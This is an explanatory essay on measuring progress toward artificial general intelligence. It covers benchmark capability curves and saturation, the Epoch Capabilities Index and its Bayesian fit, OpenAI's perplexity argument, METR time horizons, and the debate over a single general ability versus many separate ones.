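# One scaling curve or many capability curves: two routes to artificial general intelligence

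## What a capability curve is and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers who forecast its arrival often extend a single trend line, such as one for a composite of test scores, into the future. Critics reply that general intelligence covers many tasks and that AI's progress on each follows its own line, so a single line can misstate both how far AI has come and how far it has to go.

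Both camps can draw evidence from the same models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests, places Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 166, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores suggest steady progress on everything, but success rates on individual research jobs vary widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents finish jobs on their own at rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work tasks, and none, including the two at the top of the index,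 met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Benchmarks and the shape of their curves

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems scored by running the code to check that it works. The score is usually the share of problems solved, and many developers publish only that number. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complains about this in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), because outsiders cannot tell where a model does poorly without a breakdown by type of question.

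A capability curve plots performance on one task or group of tasks against something that grows, such as time or training compute (the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model). A score of this kind cannot drop below zero or climb above 100%, so the curve has to flatten at both ends. In between it rises because the problems differ in difficulty. A weak model solves almost none of them, a somewhat better one reaches the difficulty at which most of the problems cluster, and after that only the hardest few are left. The standard formula for such an S-shape is the logistic curve:

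$$S(x) = f + \frac{c - f}{1 + e^{-k(x - m)}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's ability (or whatever is on the horizontal axis), $f$ is the floor, $c$ the ceiling, $m$ the midpoint and $k$ the steepness. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Mistakes in the answer key can keep the ceiling below 100%. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, the same gain in ability that lifts one model from 50% to 73% would lift another from 95% to only 98%, and a third from 2% to only 5%.

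*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traced the best score that any model had reached at each date on five benchmarks and fitted three kinds of line to each. A logistic curve, which has this S-shape, fitted best for GPQA Diamond, with an estimated ceiling of 92%, and for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with an estimated ceiling of 94%. Straight lines fitted better on the two mathematics benchmarks, and the best-fitting curve for HumanEval levelled off at an impossible 104%. These results are weak evidence for the S-shape as an empirical law, because each benchmark had only seven to ten points and the three fits for MMLU hardly differed. The better reason to expect an S-shape is that scores have a floor and a ceiling.

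The fitted ceilings are even less reliable. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026), a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts the top GPQA accuracy in 2025 at 93%, already a point above the ceiling Krakauer estimated. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so points from that stretch barely constrain the ceiling.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Krakauer sets the threshold at 90% and measures the loss of separation directly, as the spread of scores among models released at about the same time. When that spread shrinks towards zero, the benchmark is no longer informative. Benchmarks with steep curves saturate fastest, because a small gain in ability takes a model most of the way from floor to ceiling.

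Developers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so they cannot be combined into a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from before the language-model boom. Someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

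Composite indices such as the ECI are one way to address the problem, and the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is another. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. This puts very different models on one scale. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

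But the time horizon saturates too. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What stands on the horizontal axis

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. The best-known ones predict training loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of a text, and they look roughly like this:

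$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here, $C$ is training compute, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from smaller training runs. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 11%. This relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, which is much of the reason people trust extrapolation in AI.

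But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and it only loosely predicts how well a model will do the particular tasks people use it for. Suppose a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently. Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on the whole task from 12% to 82%. A smooth improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in a task score, and the loss formula doesn't predict which tasks are about to jump.

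Most forecasts of AGI plot scores against time rather than compute. Such a curve combines the effects of everything that changed between one model and the next, including larger training runs, better algorithms, new data and longer reasoning before the answer. Extending it assumes that these changes will together keep raising scores at the same pace, but the pace can rise or fall. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports on an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal research that METR carried out in 2026. Scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not sped up to match, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI itself. A curve against training compute alone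 would not have predicted this acceleration, while a curve against time shows it but not its cause, and so gives little idea of whether it will last.

The horizontal axis can also be spending per answer. According to Science News, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on one reasoning benchmark in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in its expensive one. The price of a given level of performance also falls quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on a rival composite index, at roughly 15% of the cost per task, about two months after Astra's release.

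### What "general" has meant

Older ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical work. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. To pass a test often credited to Steve Wozniak, a machine must make coffee in a stranger's house. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes how common definitions narrowed to what a person can do at a computer when robots kept failing at physical tasks.

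Three kinds of definition of artificial general intelligence remain in use. The most common requires a system to match or beat people at most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Another requires a system to pass a battery of cognitive tests at the level of a well-educated adult, as in the ten-domain score that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. The third, which comes from the computer scientist François Chollet, requires a system to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

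None of these sets a precise threshold for AGI. Google DeepMind researchers tried to be more exact in 2023 by defining levels of AGI, but they did not specify which tasks to test or how many of them a system must handle to count as general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people, because different problems require different abilities, and some of these abilities interfere with each other.

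### Three views and where they part

The single-ability view is that one underlying ability determines performance on most tasks, so one curve is enough to track progress toward AGI, which arrives when that curve passes some level.

On the many-abilities view, AI abilities are largely separate, and each has its own curve. AGI comes from building enough of these abilities, so a forecaster has to track the weakest abilities as closely as the strongest.

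The learning-efficiency view defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills quickly, so no list of skills, however long, amounts to it. Its supporters can cite *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reports that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

These views disagree about how many dimensions the scores have. If there is only one, a model's place on a single scale predicts how it will do on every benchmark. As evidence against this, people often cite the fact that AI does well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. The AI Index gives an example from 2025: a Google model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Andrej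 Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, he wrote that human abilities, by contrast, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

Jaggedness alone does not show that capability has several dimensions. If every model has the same peaks and dips and the newer ones are just higher overall, a single number can still rank them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a set of AI systems and found something close to this pattern. Language and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) were near the top in most systems, planning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were near the bottom, and the systems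 differed mainly in level. A change in models' rank from one kind of task to another is better evidence for several dimensions. For example, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI, 166 to 164, but loses to it on the software engineering version, 164 to 167. Statistical analysis is needed to tell whether gaps of that size matter.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and the views also differ on why. Krakauer lists several possible explanations. The models may share a mechanism or merely training text, later models may be better at everything for unrelated reasons, and laboratories optimise for the benchmarks they know about. The single-ability view depends on a shared mechanism, or at least a good deal of transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on untrained ones. Without transfer, scores could still rise together because companies pay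 for progress on all the benchmarks at once. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats training effort as limited and proves that, within its model, effort on one ability can come at the expense of others unless they share structure.

Another question is whether the average skill or the weakest one determines when AGI arrives. The three OpenAI success rates given above have an average of 46%. If a job required one task of each kind, failures were independent, and no human could rescue a failed task, the whole job would succeed about 7% of the time. The relevant figure is closer to the average for an employer who can give the weak parts to a person, but an employer who wants to replace that person is limited by the lowest rate, 25%. An average can mislead even within one kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*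 (2026) points out that a model with very good average accuracy is hard to use when nobody can predict which prompts it will get wrong.

Finally, the curves may not represent real work. Timothy B. Lee observes that benchmark tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can shift halfway through. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the same objection to the time horizon, using METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR has since tried tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

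AI is nevertheless improving at real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* accepts that such figures are impressive, but argues that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than benchmark trends imply, so the gap widens every month. A widening gap would mean that the benchmark curve has the wrong slope, so forecasts based on it could not be corrected just by adding a constant delay.

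## The case for one general ability measured on one scale

The first argument for the single-ability view comes from how developers train language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. A model that can multiply will better predict what follows "seventeen times six is", and a model that can identify what a program is for will better predict its next line. This one task therefore rewards skill at nearly everything people write down, without separate training in translation, arithmetic or programming. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could use a few examples in its prompt to pick up a new task it had not been specifically trained on.

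The single-ability view also rests on the scaling laws for loss. OpenAI researchers published them in 2020, with separate trends for model size, data and compute. Two years later, a DeepMind team showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text. This changed the recommended balance between model size and data, but loss still followed a smooth formula.

If more compute lowers loss along a known curve, and lower loss makes a model better at everything, then a single curve underlies all the separate task curves, and each of them shows only part of it.

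### OpenAI's perplexity numbers

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument with figures that AI companies normally keep secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining and had no further training, starting with GPT-3.5. For a test text of $N$ tokens, log-perplexity is

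$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws, measured here on text that OpenAI kept out of training. Perplexity itself is $e$ raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

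GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 per token, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki calls such models compressors, because a text takes less storage when a model can predict it. Under the same assumption, an ideal code based on GPT-3.5 would need about 1.4 bits per token, and one based on the later model about 1.1.

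Pachocki associates those small differences with large changes in what models can do. At 0.99 a model could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91 it could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI later trained into its reasoning models. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the model at 0.76 began to solve them one after another. On his account, pretraining creates abilities and the later stages of training draw them out, so a measure of pretraining tracks the source of general intelligence. He expects more large changes around 0.68 to 0.70 and wants developers to agree on limits tied partly to this measure.

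The thresholds are weaker evidence than they look because Pachocki matched them to abilities after the fact, and he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify an ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that perplexity fell as mathematics improved, but asks how much of the link exists only because everything about these models improves over time.

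He also points out that perplexity in OpenAI's graph hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started to fall quickly again only from GPT-5.3 onwards. Yet METR's time horizon grew about 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and to the move to models that reason at length before they answer. Pachocki lists the same gap among the weaknesses of his measure, since step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. Anyone who had forecast AI progress from this curve alone in 2023 would have missed most of what happened over the next two and a half years.

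Some of the flatness could come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model's losses on a line of code add up to 8 and the tokenizer cuts the line into ten tokens, its loss per token is 0.8. With a tokenizer that cuts the same line into eight longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss per token of 1.0. Mowshowitz worries that the graph may not correct for the change. If it doesn't, and the newer tokens are longer, the graph would understate progress in exactly the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

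According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. A company that adds more code to its training data will improve on such a test faster than it improves at, say, history. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph because, given what OpenAI trained them on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, since each company has its own tokenizer and mix of data. Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and tokenizer to score one model, MAI-2 Base, and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte of text instead, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not of the choice of text. Text that is easy to predict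 can also be false, and Google DeepMind researchers object, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low score does not prove a model accurate.

No one knows the floor of the scaling law, $L_\infty$, for OpenAI's code either. If it were 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of GPT-4's loss above the floor. If it were 0.3, the same drop would have removed a quarter. Pachocki expects progress on perplexity to slow near the floor while each further gain brings a larger leap in ability, so even a perfectly measured curve could flatten while AI kept improving.

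The single-ability view could still be right, because pretraining and post-training may both raise the same underlying ability. But its supporters then need something other than perplexity to measure that ability in finished models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns many scores into one

The ECI is based on finished models' benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and two of its employees co-wrote. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test. No single benchmark covers the whole range of models, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, while the strongest recent models would all score near the top on older, easier tests.

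Their formula is the logistic curve again, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$. It is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly, and the method estimates it from scores. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. $\alpha_b$ is the slope of the curve, which is steeper when a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard.

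Each model gets one number, which has to account for its scores on everything from common-sense questions to programming. This assumes that models have a single general ability, and how well the formula reproduces the scores is a test of that assumption.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 2. A model with capability 2.0 is one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one. Frontier models in the paper gained about 0.55 units a year, so the best model would be at 2.55 a year later and 3.10 a year after that.

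| Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 88% | 12% |
| 2.55 | 96% | 29% |
| 3.10 | 99% | 55% |

A model that gains the same amount of ability every year would seem to have nearly stopped improving on the easy benchmark and to be speeding up on the hard one. The single-ability view's best explanation for the variety of capability curves is that one steadily growing ability would produce differently shaped curves on tests of different difficulty.

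To fit the formula, the researchers have to infer capabilities and difficulties from scores. Suppose model P scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 2, the hard benchmark must be one unit harder than the easy one. P's scores therefore place both benchmarks on the same scale, which makes it possible to compare models that have taken only one of them. If model Q has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, it must be one unit more capable than P and should score 88% on the easy benchmark.

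In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the links conflict, so Ho and colleagues look for the values that best fit all the scores. They start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. The fit takes a few seconds. It uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume any trend over time.

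The data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full table. The researchers dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would have provided too little overlap between benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, run the same way for each model, and others came from outside sources whose testing conditions varied. Epoch now asks for at least four scores per model and runs some tests itself partly because developers can choose which results to publish.

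The fit has no unique answer until someone chooses where zero is and how big a unit is, as with a temperature scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Dividing every capability and difficulty by 10 while multiplying every slope by 10 doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

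The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, a test that is slightly too hard for them looks much like one that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. If so, forecasts of when AI will master them would be too late.

### The Bayesian version

In 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change was made to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and to allow models to be compared directly. The formula for the expected score is the same, but the fit now gives a range of values for each capability, with a probability for each value, instead of a single best value.

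Epoch AI's method begins with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the scores. *Methodology* lists very wide priors for capability and difficulty, so the scores almost entirely determine those estimates. Epoch assumes that the benchmarks' slopes vary around a common centre and estimates from the data how much they vary. A benchmark with only a few results therefore gets a slope close to the typical one, unless its own results clearly indicate a different slope.

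Next the method needs to know how far an actual score can stray from the expected one. Epoch uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and gives each benchmark its own amount of noise $\sigma_b$:

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected score. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, a score expected to be 50% typically differs from that value by 10 percentage points, and one expected to be 95% by about 4. Least squares gives a five-point error the same weight in both cases. The new method gives it more weight near the ends of the range and less weight on noisy benchmarks.

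A sampling program then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, drawing each set about in proportion to its probability given the priors and scores. Epoch stretches and shifts every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model's published ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. To compare two models, one can count the draws in which the first is ahead of the second.

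Epoch defined the scale by fixing the scores of the two anchor models, so those scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals measure how precisely a model is located on the scale. Their calculation assumes that one number per model is enough, so they don't measure how likely it is that models belong on a single scale.

The methodology page also lists WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. On these figures, a model with an ECI of 169 should score about 87% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, so only WeirdML would still distinguish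 it from a stronger model.

### The trend and the newest values

When Ho and colleagues plotted the best model at each date, the points lay close to a straight line rising at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecaster who had drawn the line in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

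Two lines may describe the trend better than one. In the best fit with one bend, the slope rises from 0.35 to 0.69 in April 2024, so progress roughly doubles in speed. Ho and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result, because their detection method found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, which makes the bend more believable, although both measures depend on the tests that researchers were choosing at the time.

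Capability on this scale also rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which connects the index to the older argument from loss. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models. They compared models only within a generation, since those share algorithms and data. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units. At a fixed amount of compute, better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. With only four models per generation, the estimates are very uncertain, and the yearly reduction in compute could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold.

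The most impressive result is that models' capability scores predict their METR time horizons, which were not used to fit the scores. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had published time horizons, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). They repeated the test with each of the 18 single benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR's data, and the median $R^2$ was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, did worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. On the single-ability view, the capability score predicts better because METR's tasks require general ability, which a mix of many tests measures better than any one test.

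The index's correlation with METR's time horizons could have less exciting explanations. Single benchmarks saturate, and most of them share fewer models with METR's data, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison. Six of them still correlated more strongly than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each comparison used at most 13 models, and a very high correlation across so few points can easily be luck. A more serious problem is that newer models are better on both measures, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate. A tougher test would be whether the index can predict which of several models released in the same month has the longest time horizon.

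The fitted relation between capability and time horizon $h$, in minutes, is

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The formula gives a time horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's measurements. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The paper's main text puts the doubling time at around five months, but a footnote puts it at about four. The formula's result matches the footnote, and it would be five months if the trend were at the bottom of its confidence interval.

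Ho and colleagues extend the line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be full 168-hour weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 full weeks or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The same forecast could therefore mean a project of a few months or nearly a year, depending on how a reader counts a week.

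By autumn 2026, the top scores on the index were well above GPT-5's. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Astra and Fable 5.1 were both two or three points lower in Lee's earlier analysis. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can change when results come in for other models, and a change of two or three points may not reflect anything about the model itself.

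From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose 19 points in about thirteen months. The paper's trend of 0.55 units a year implies a rise of 13 to 16 points over that period, depending on which of the two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as the anchor, so the pace has held up and perhaps increased a little. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, a 19-point rise would have lengthened the time horizon from 3 hours for GPT-5 to about 42 hours for Astra. Nobody can check this with much confidence, because the time horizon measure was already saturating with Claude Opus 4.6, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

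For the models of November 2026, the ranking to use is from a rival composite index by Artificial Analysis, which places Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. Those points are on a different scale, so they cannot be added to GPT-6 Astra's ECI score of 169. The two indices also disagree slightly about older models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on the ECI, but Opus 5.5 leads by about two points on the Artificial Analysis index. If there is one general ability, at least one of these indices measures it imperfectly.

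### Whether the units mean anything

Epoch agrees that the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as a day at 23°C is not 15% hotter than one at 20°C. The arbitrary zero and unit cause no problems as long as people compare differences between scores and not ratios.

Epoch describes the index as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Under the formula, equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a gain of 0.55 units triples the odds, whether it takes a model from 12% to 29% or from 88% to 96%. Whether these are equal gains in ability is a judgment that can't be settled by benchmark scores. The rise from 12% to 29% might hardly matter to someone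 who wants an assistant, while the rise from 88% to 96% cuts failures by two thirds for someone who wants to leave a machine unattended.

The problem goes deeper than taste, because other scales fit the data exactly as well. Define $\theta = e^{C}$ and $\delta = e^{D}$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\theta^{\alpha}}{\theta^{\alpha} + \delta^{\alpha}}$$

The scales $C$ and $\theta$ give the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark and rank the models in the same order. But the frontier rises in a straight line on $C$ and grows by 73% a year on $\theta$. METR's time horizon, which grows exponentially, is related to $C$ in the same way as $\theta$ but with a larger exponent. The same models with the same scores can therefore show steady progress on one graph and explosive progress on another, and we can't settle which shape is real without some outside reason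 to prefer one scale.

The choice of scale doesn't affect forecasts that don't depend on the shape of the curve. The models rank in the same order on both scales, and the formula predicts the same score for a given model on a given test. If the trend continues, both scales also give the same date for when the best model should reach 90% on a benchmark. To forecast AGI, however, someone has to decide which value of the index counts as AGI, because the fit doesn't determine it.

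Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in familiar jumps, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.05 units on their index). They acknowledge that people have only vague intuitions about how much better GPT-5 is, and that it is unclear what a system two such jumps further on could do. Converting the index into time horizons gives more concrete units, but the forecast then depends on a relation fitted to much weaker models.

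### How much one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They chose one because it was the simplest thing to try. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is a strong result for one number per model, given how different the benchmarks are.

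The formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash lower. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite a principal components analysis, a method for finding the main dimensions in a set of scores, which found a similar second dimension. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI yet excel in its own field.

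The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 in the current index, and Ho and colleagues think their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method also counts each benchmark once, however many questions it has. If someone split a mathematics test in two and entered the halves separately, mathematics would count twice, and models good at mathematics would move up without answering any extra questions. The index's measure of general ability therefore partly reflects which tests people have chosen to write and run. Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would raise a model's index score more than its ability. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do this more than others.

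With a fit of 81%, one number is a good way to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5 but a poor way to choose between two models released in the same season. The data run from early, weak models to GPT-5, and almost any sensible measure would put most models in the right order over that range. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress on the trend. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that gap changes the expected score by at most 10 percentage points, and a company's extra work on code or images could easily have a larger effect.

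## The case for many separate abilities, covered one by one

If a company's extra work on code or images can outweigh months of general progress, general progress may just be the sum of many such efforts. Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham sets out this possibility in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Google had released Gemini 3 with a table that put it ahead on nineteen benchmarks, and Burnham asked why one model should lead on so many tests that supposedly measure different things.

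He describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many abilities, and developers must do completely unrelated work to improve each one. They do this work because customers want models that can handle many kinds of task.

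At different times, AI has looked like a set of separate abilities and like one general ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Burnham finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a weak second dimension of the scores. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not turned out exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, but skills learned from such data could still generalise widely. A cleaner test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders can't identify one because they don't know what the models saw in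 training.

Burnham quotes Steve Newman, who writes the Second Thoughts newsletter, asking how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution when it is similar enough to the training data that success needs little generalisation. For a model trained on thousands of lease disputes, most new lease disputes will be in distribution.

Covering abilities one by one could be enough for AGI, because the most common definition is based on what a system can do, not how it learned to do it. If training covered most paid cognitive work, the system would meet OpenAI's definition even if its skill at chemistry contributed nothing to its skill at tax law. Newman raises the related question of whether superhuman breadth of knowledge could compensate for slow learning in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, but leaves it open.

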